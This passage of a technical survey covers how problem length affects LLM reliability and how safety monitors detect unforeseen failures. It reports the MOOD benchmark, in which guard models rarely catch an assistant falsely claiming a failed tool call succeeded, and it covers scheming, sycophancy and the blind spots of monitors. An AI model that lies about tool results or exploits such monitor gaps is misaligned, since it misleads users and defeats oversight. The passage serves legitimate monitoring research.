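Each extra requirement in the previous section lengthened the prompt, so a developer could count the requirements. Other problems can require much longer solutions without a longer prompt. A request to solve a puzzle with 12 disks looks almost the same as a request to solve it with three, but the solution can have hundreds of times as many steps.

### Three kinds of length

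A problem can be longer than familiar versions because its prompt has more tokens, its solution takes more steps, or its parts are nested more deeply. A request to sort four thousand dishwasher reviews has many tokens and many steps but no nesting, since the model can judge each review separately. The expression 2 × (3 + 4 × (5 + 1)) is short but nested, because the outer bracket depends on the result of the inner one.

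Counting tokens is enough to catch the first kind. If no reference request contains more than 50 reviews, a request with 4,000 is easy to spot by its length.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how a token counter can miss the other two. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves and M(1) = 1, then

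M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Prompts for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be identical except for the number of disks, but the shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 4,095 with 12. Each extra disk also adds a level of nesting, because the solution for n disks contains two solutions for n − 1.

### Multiplying longer numbers

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied multiplication by drawing each calculation as a computation graph. Each number in the calculation is a point, and arrows connect it to the numbers calculated from it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry. Then 7 × 4 = 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and the answer is 343. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider. The number of one-digit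 products rises from nine for two three-digit numbers to 25 for two five-digit numbers.

In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy was 4%, according to Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Accuracy*.

To test whether the models lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million smaller multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not fix this, and neither did continuing to train long after its accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving.

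They conclude that the models matched familiar pieces of computation graphs instead of learning a general method. The partial calculations needed for problems the models solved had appeared in the training data more often than those needed for problems they got wrong. This is only a correlation, and calculations with many zeros, for example, might be both common and easy. Stronger evidence comes from multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data. At least one mistake appeared in the written steps for 82.3% of a model's correct answers, so those steps can't have been the whole source of the answers.

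Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors must build up in long calculations. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, c the highest chance of getting back to a correct value after an error, and sₙ the chance of being correct after n steps. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

and as n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. They assume that recovery happens only by luck, which makes c very small. But if a model checked its work and recovered 9% of the time, the limit would be 90%, so the argument is much weaker for models that can correct themselves.

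The earlier accuracy figures are out of date. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without written reasoning, but five-digit problems are still too hard for frontier models to solve this way. Written reasoning helps, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

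Language models become less reliable even at addition as the numbers get longer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most of the models made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution showed no significant drop in accuracy. Newer models have since replaced these, but the advantage of running code should remain, since a program adds 100-digit numbers as reliably as short ones.

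### A dispute over puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason at length before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: solving the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

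Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. The paper concludes that these models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity.

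The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river-crossing puzzles. If so, novelty would be part of the explanation, but they did not search any training data. The river-crossing puzzle also has more options at each move, which could make it harder.

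Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some of the river puzzles were also impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The boat held three people, so six or more pairs could not cross. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

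A revised version of the Apple paper leaves out the impossible river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. This doesn't change the main result, because the models' accuracy had already collapsed on smaller puzzles. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the models reached the token limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

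That could explain incomplete answers, but not wrong moves near the beginning. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. The models never reached the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main problem.

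Lawsen's program test shows that the models could state the method. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard teaching examples, so the models may have recalled one. Writing a program also doesn't require the models to carry out the moves.

The experiments support only the narrower claim that these models could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even with enough room and with the method in the prompt. They don't show that the models could not reason, or that later models would fail at the same sizes. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a sharp collapse on larger puzzles, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview among the models tested. But the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a task of over a million steps, about the length of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, by splitting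 it between many separate model calls.

### Knowing a plan and carrying it out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that critics had mistaken failures of execution (carrying out steps) for failures of reasoning. To test execution alone, they gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total is 12 after the first word and 7 after the second. The task requires no planning (deciding which steps to take) or outside knowledge.

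If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, the product rule from the previous section gives its chance of completing t steps as pᵗ. The number of steps at which this chance drops to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693. The table applies the same calculation to the Tower of Hanoi.

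| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors at 99% per move | Chance of no errors at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 2% |

Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a small constant error rate per move is enough to turn good results into almost total failure within a few disks. A model can therefore seem to collapse at a certain number of disks even though it is no worse at each move.

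In the experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The largest of the first models tested, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of getting everything right fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had changed its previous total by the right amount, so that an early mistake would not count again later. This score also declined.

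The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models in the first group were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length contributed to the decline. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

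Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a list full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context, and they did not refer back to their old answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first.

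The researchers then gave each model all the words at once and measured how many it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to about 99.8%. This task is less strict than the Tower of Hanoi, because the numbers can be added in any order.

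These results cast doubt on a stronger claim by Patil and colleagues, who varied the kinds of length separately in algebra problems. All seven of their models could add up 12 small products, as in 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + ..., but their accuracy fell sharply somewhere between 20 and 30 products. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a hard architectural limit on how many results a model can hold at once. But a model that writes out its work can add each product to a running total, much as GPT-5 could with its list of words. The seven models were also small or fairly old.

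Some of Patil and colleagues' other results don't seem to come from accumulating errors either. When each step depended on the one before, GPT-4o mini got every problem right with up to four steps and none right with five or more. A constant error rate can't produce such a drop, so the model may have changed its approach, or something else about the test may have changed. *LEAD* (2026) could help explain such failures because it requires the model to write both the move and the resulting position at every step. This lets researchers distinguish choosing the wrong move from losing track of the position.

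### What length does to a detector's scores

A detector could add up the log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens or average them, as perplexity does. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of two numbers, each digit is one token, and the model gives each digit a probability of one in ten. Two three-digit numbers then contribute 6 · log(1/10) ≈ −13.8 to the total log-probability, and two 20-digit numbers contribute 40 · log(1/10) ≈ −92.1. The perplexity of the digits is 10 in both cases.

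The sum would flag the longer numbers, but so would counting tokens, which takes much less computation. The sum also fails when the new texts are shorter, as with the film reviews in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. When the short reviews were the reference instead, perplexity detected the long ones fairly well, wrongly flagging 8.6% of the short ones at 95% recall. But the two collections also differ in source and style, so this doesn't show that perplexity responds to length.

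Neither score measures the number of steps. Replacing "3 disks" with "12 disks" barely changes the number of tokens, and both phrases are ordinary.

A detector could instead score the model's answer, where the extra steps would appear as text. But *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response tend to be more predictable than those at the beginning, which raises the average log-probability of long responses. If the first 200 tokens of an answer each have a probability of one in four and all later ones have a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 4 for a 200-token answer and about 2.1 for a 2,000-token answer. A detector that flags high perplexity would rate the longer answer as more familiar.

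High average accuracy per token can also hide errors that make a solution wrong. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models trained on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks still got at least 99.75% of tokens right with 12 disks, but the share of fully correct solutions varied between training runs. A 12-disk solution takes at least 4,095 moves, so with at least one token per move, an error rate of 0.25% means about ten or more wrong tokens, and one can be enough to make the solution wrong.

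Scores based on the model's uncertainty may do better, as they did on SCAN's length split, but a web-trained model may still be confident when it makes a mistake in a long list of moves.

### Estimating the number of steps

For a known puzzle, a developer can calculate the number of steps directly. A program could read "12 disks" in the prompt, work out that the solution takes 4,095 moves, and compare this with the longest solution the model has completed reliably. The program would need a formula for each type of problem, and a developer can infer little about the limit for one type from the limit for another, as the river puzzle showed. Even within one puzzle, the number of moves is an imperfect guide to where a model will fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks.

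The amount of reasoning is another possible signal. In the Apple experiments, the models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. The same number of tokens could therefore come from an easy puzzle or one far too large for the model. A detector would need an estimate of the problem's size to tell them apart.

Researchers have also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used them to predict the difficulty of competitive programming problems, after removing the effect of response length. During generation, the best probe for each reasoning model explained 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty.

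Other probes predict whether the answer will be correct. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews several, with reported AUROCs of 0.79 after the first step and over 0.9 at intermediate answers, but warns that most of these studies did not control for difficulty. The probes may therefore detect that a problem is hard rather than that a particular attempt is going wrong. This is less of a drawback when the aim is to detect long problems because they are hard. However, such a probe could also flag hard problems that are short, and a long problem may still be familiar.

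Probes also need to outperform a baseline that uses only the position in the text and the number of turns so far. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes this comparison, which seems a sensible minimum for any detector of this kind.

Length can also cause problems for probes. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes to estimate how far a model had got through its reasoning. The probes worked to some extent, but did considerably worse on long examples held back from training. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a probe on small versions of a puzzle and tested whether it flags larger ones.

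The number of steps also depends on the method the model uses. Patil and colleagues asked models to add up to 300 copies of the same number. Claude 3.5 Haiku always got this right because it multiplied instead, while Llama 3 8B failed at 25 or more copies. A model that can run code needs only a few lines to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, although the solution has 32,767 moves. A detector based only on the number of moves would flag this request whether or not the model could run code.

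## Failed tool calls in a safety monitor

A model that runs code or calls another tool may tell the user that the call worked when it failed. Companies that deploy models often try to catch this behaviour with a guard model, a second model that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Whether a failed call is a new kind of input then depends on the guard model's training data, not the first model's.

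In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models catch kinds of failure that were missing from their training, and whether novelty detectors can help. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). In one example from its tests, a user asks for a gym playlist with three songs. The assistant calls the right function, the function returns an error, and the assistant replies that the playlist is ready. The request, the error message and the cheerful reply are all ordinary, and the only thing wrong is that the reply claims success after an error.

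### Leaving failures out of the training data

Developers train commercial guard models on very large safety datasets, so researchers would struggle to find a failure missing from that data. Developers would probably add any such failure to the next model's training data, and the test would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that leave out certain known failures, and this training set is the reference distribution. Web text about failed function calls may well have been in the pretraining data of the models they started from, so the benchmark does not measure novelty relative to web text. The researchers argue that the test is still realistic because guard models learn which behaviour is unsafe mainly from their later training.

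A language model also checked samples of the data for the features that were supposed to be new. It found the failed-tool feature in 99.2% of the test conversations and 1.4% of the guard model's training conversations. Most of the matches in the training data were false positives. The test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so counting tokens would not be enough to identify them.

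It is less clear how familiar successful tool calls were to the guard model. The paper's opening example describes training data in which calls always succeed and count as safe, but its description of the guard model's training data mentions only prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. If that data contained few or no tool calls, both the format and the pairing of an error with a claim of success were new. The surface novelty of the format should have made detection easier.

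### What the monitors caught

The researchers combined the guard model with two of the standard novelty scores. For perplexity, they fine-tuned a model on the safe training conversations and averaged its surprise over every token of a new conversation. For the Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's activations at the last token. They then added the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · novelty score

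The weight λ is the largest that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so choosing it does not require any of the new failures. Each threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The table shows results in percent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The last column covers harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. For "stated uncertainty", another model, trained to follow instructions, rated how certain it was about whether the assistant had behaved well.

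| Monitor | Failed or missing tools caught | Average recall, all unsafe sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.6 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Ensemble of five guard models | 0.3 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Guard + perplexity | 0.1 | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis distance | 2.7 | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Guard + both | 0.7 | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 2.2 | 41.2 | 1.1 |

At a threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations, the guard model flagged only 0.6% of the 1,458 conversations in which the assistant lied about a tool, or about nine. Adding perplexity reduced this to one or two, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to about 39. The ensemble did not help because its five members gave very similar scores, unlike the members of the ensembles that worked well on SCAN.

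Part of the problem may be how the scores are combined. Feng and colleagues wanted to flag a conversation if it looked either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a weighted sum, a guard score that strongly indicates safety can cancel out a high novelty score. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. A familiar conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a combined score of 0. A lie about a failed call has a distance of 75 but a guard score of −4, so its combined score is −0.25, further below the threshold than the familiar conversation. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the two detectors would then have to share the 1% of false positives.

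### Eight surprising tokens in 400

Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's weak result to dilution. Looking token by token, they found many surprising tokens in a flattering reply to a user, but very few in a conversation where the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator. Averaging over that whole conversation hid the few surprising tokens.

The effect is easy to calculate. A token's surprise is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A surprise of 2.0 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in seven, and 6.0 nats to about one in 400. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, of which 392 average 2.0 nats and eight have 6.0. The mean is

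(392 · 2.0 + 8 · 6.0) / 400 = 2.08

so the perplexity rises only from about 7.4 to 8.0.

Familiar conversations also differ from each other. If their means follow a bell curve around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.58. If the conversations with eight surprising tokens vary just as much around 2.08, about 2% of them will exceed the threshold. The AUROC is 0.59, slightly better than guessing. For the detector to catch half of these conversations, each would have to contain about 58 tokens at 6.0 nats instead of eight.

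An obvious remedy is to score the most surprising part of the conversation instead of the average. Using only the single most surprising token would not work well, because familiar conversations can also contain very surprising tokens. If 1% of the tokens in familiar text reach 6.0 nats, a familiar conversation of 400 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one such token.

A moving window is more promising. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the highest perplexity of any short window to find local oddities in speech. If the eight surprising tokens in the example above are close together, a ten-token window containing all of them averages 5.2 nats, far above the usual 2.0.

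However, harmless conversations also contain surprising passages, such as order numbers, web addresses and foreign names. If 2% of familiar conversations contain a window that averages 5.5 nats, a threshold with 1% false positives must be at least that high, so the detector misses the window that averages 5.2. Longer conversations are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose each separate ten-token window in harmless text has a 1 in 4,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm is then about 1% for a conversation of 400 tokens and about 10% for one of 4,000.

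Researchers have found similar trade-offs with other token scores. The detector in *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) combines several summaries of the token scores, because averaging can dilute a few decisive tokens and taking the maximum can overreact to isolated noise. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average over ten tokens, to keep a long context from diluting the signal. But their probes were trained on labelled examples to recognize harmful requests, so they should not give an order number a high score, whereas a detector that measures only surprise easily could.

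For a windowed score to work, the surprising tokens would also have to be in the assistant's false report of success. If calls always succeeded in the training conversations, the perplexity model may assign high probability to "Great news!" after a call, and the error message may be the most surprising part. The same error message would appear if the assistant had admitted the failure, so the detector could flag honest and dishonest replies about equally often.

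Dilution can't explain the Mahalanobis distance's low recall, because that detector used only the last token's activations, which can draw on the whole conversation. Averaging the activations over all tokens lowered recall on the failed-tool test from 2.7% to 0.1%, and taking the largest value in each dimension lowered it to 0.0%. The second method mixes values from different tokens, so it doesn't show how well a windowed score would work. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's activations may not preserve distinctions that were irrelevant in training, as with the classifier that represented dogs much like cats.

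### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The combination of guard model and Mahalanobis distance caught 2.7% of the lies about tools and flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. Suppose this monitor reads 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a lie about a failed tool, 100 are harmless ones in Swahili and the other 9,800 are ordinary and safe. It would flag about 199 conversations, of which about 98 would be in Swahili, another 98 would be ordinary and only three would contain lies.

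Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced its false alarm rate in Swahili to 7.6%, and its average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%.

It may seem surprising that 20 examples make such a difference among tens of thousands, but the formula for the distance explains how they can. Suppose the detector has 40,000 reference conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

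1 + (20 / 40,000) · 100² = 6

and the distance of a Swahili conversation falls from 100 to 100/√6, or about 41. The very remoteness of the added examples gives them a large effect on the variance.

This also makes the remedy risky, because the detector now treats the whole direction as more normal, including for unsafe conversations in Swahili. MOOD's unsafe test sets include none in Swahili, so the unchanged average recall doesn't show whether the monitor would miss those conversations. Similarly, if a developer added examples of honest replies to failed tool calls, failed calls would look more familiar, and the detector might miss some of the few lies it had caught before.

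MOOD includes no test set of honest replies to failed tool calls. The Mahalanobis combination caught 39 lies, but it may have flagged some of them because of the tool call or the error message, and it might have flagged an honest reply too.

### Where novelty detectors helped

The other test sets cover jailbreaks, hidden tool calls, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy (flattering users instead of telling them the truth) and attempts to control the user. With both detectors added, recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks, from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming and from 49.9% to 59.9% on sycophancy. Average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%.

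That average includes a set of familiar unsafe conversations, on which the guard model already had a recall of 90.8%. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, where average recall rose from 54.0% to 67.8%. On the two tool tests and insecure code, it stayed at about 1%.

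The improvement also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, the guard model alone reached 44.1%, and combining it with the Mahalanobis distance raised that to 56.3%. The paper's tables give slightly different averages for the same monitors at 1%, so differences of a point or two don't mean much.

Larger models generally did better. Guard models based on Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. The smallest model reached 36.7% when combined with both detectors, slightly more than the largest one without them. Guard models based on Gemma 2 also improved with size, but their recall when combined with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. The researchers suspect that their training settings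 did not suit the largest model. No monitor of any size had a recall above 5.3% on failed tool calls.

Training on a related failure helped much more than either novelty detector. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden tool calls to the guard model's training data, its recall on failed or missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding all six other sets raised it only to 30.7%. The model may have learned something about dishonesty with tools, or it may just have become suspicious of tool calls. A test on honest tool calls would help distinguish the two. More varied training was not a general solution, since recall on insecure code was still only 1.9% after training on the other six sets.

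*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) paired a guard model with a novelty detector before MOOD did. It flags an input whose Mahalanobis distance from both the safe and the unsafe examples is too large. It averages the token embeddings, which was one of the less successful choices in Feng and colleagues' tests.

### Reading the prompt and the response together

Detecting a lie about a tool requires comparing what the tool returned with what the assistant claimed. A small example shows how a distance could do this. Let p be +1 if the call succeeded and −1 if it failed, and let r be +1 if the assistant reports success and −1 if it reports failure. Suppose that half of the calls in the reference data fail and that the report matches the result 95% of the time. Both variables then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

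D² = (p² − 2 · 0.9 · p · r + r²) / (1 − 0.9²)

This is about 1.05 for an honest report and 20 for a false claim of success. A detector that used only p or only r would not flag the false claim, because failed calls and reports of success are both common.

This works only if the reference data contain failed calls with honest reports. If every call in the data succeeds, p and r are always +1, and the detector cannot learn that they should match. It can only detect that a failed call is new, whatever the assistant says about it. If honest failures are added to the data, the error message becomes familiar and only the mismatch is new, provided that the detector measures how p and r vary together.

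*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) describes a detector that works roughly this way. It embeds the prompt and the response separately and joins the two vectors. A language model generates 200 examples that fit a named category and 200 that don't, and the detector fits a multidimensional bell curve to each group. It then compares a new pair's probability under the two curves. A full covariance matrix would require estimating over 8 million numbers, so Tint keeps only the variance of each dimension and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the response. The detector failed completely when it used the full matrix.

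One of Tint's tests resembles MOOD's missing-tool case. It contains 300 ordinary requests and 560 that a model can't answer without an external tool, such as questions about the current weather. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means it flagged all the right cases and nothing else. A detector that used only the prompt reached 0.943. The two also compute their scores differently, so using the response may not account for the whole improvement.

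Tint's detector detects requests that need a missing tool, whether or not the assistant lies about it, so its high score does not mean that it would have solved MOOD's test. The detector also needs a name for the category, here "impossible to answer", and examples of it. A developer who anticipated the failure could catch much of it with an ordinary program that checks whether the function exists and whether it returned an error. A language model would then only have to judge whether the reply admitted the problem.

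In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (September 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of writing a reply. They gave it a prompt and a response and asked whether the response showed a certain kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. On the 31 benchmarks where they could ask this as a yes-or-no question, the median AUROC was 0.886. They note that many failures depend on a relation that the response alone does not reveal, such as the one between a claim and what the model that wrote it believes. But when they added relevant information that a monitor might have and the conversation lacked, the result clearly improved on only one of four benchmarks.

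These results are hard to compare with MOOD's. If the scores for failures and harmless responses follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.886 corresponds to a recall of only about 27% at a 1% false positive rate. The question also describes the failure, and Guo and colleagues did not restrict Jev's training data, so they measured how well it detects known failures rather than unforeseen ones. Nobody appears to have tested Jev, Tint's detector or a windowed perplexity score on MOOD's failed tool calls.
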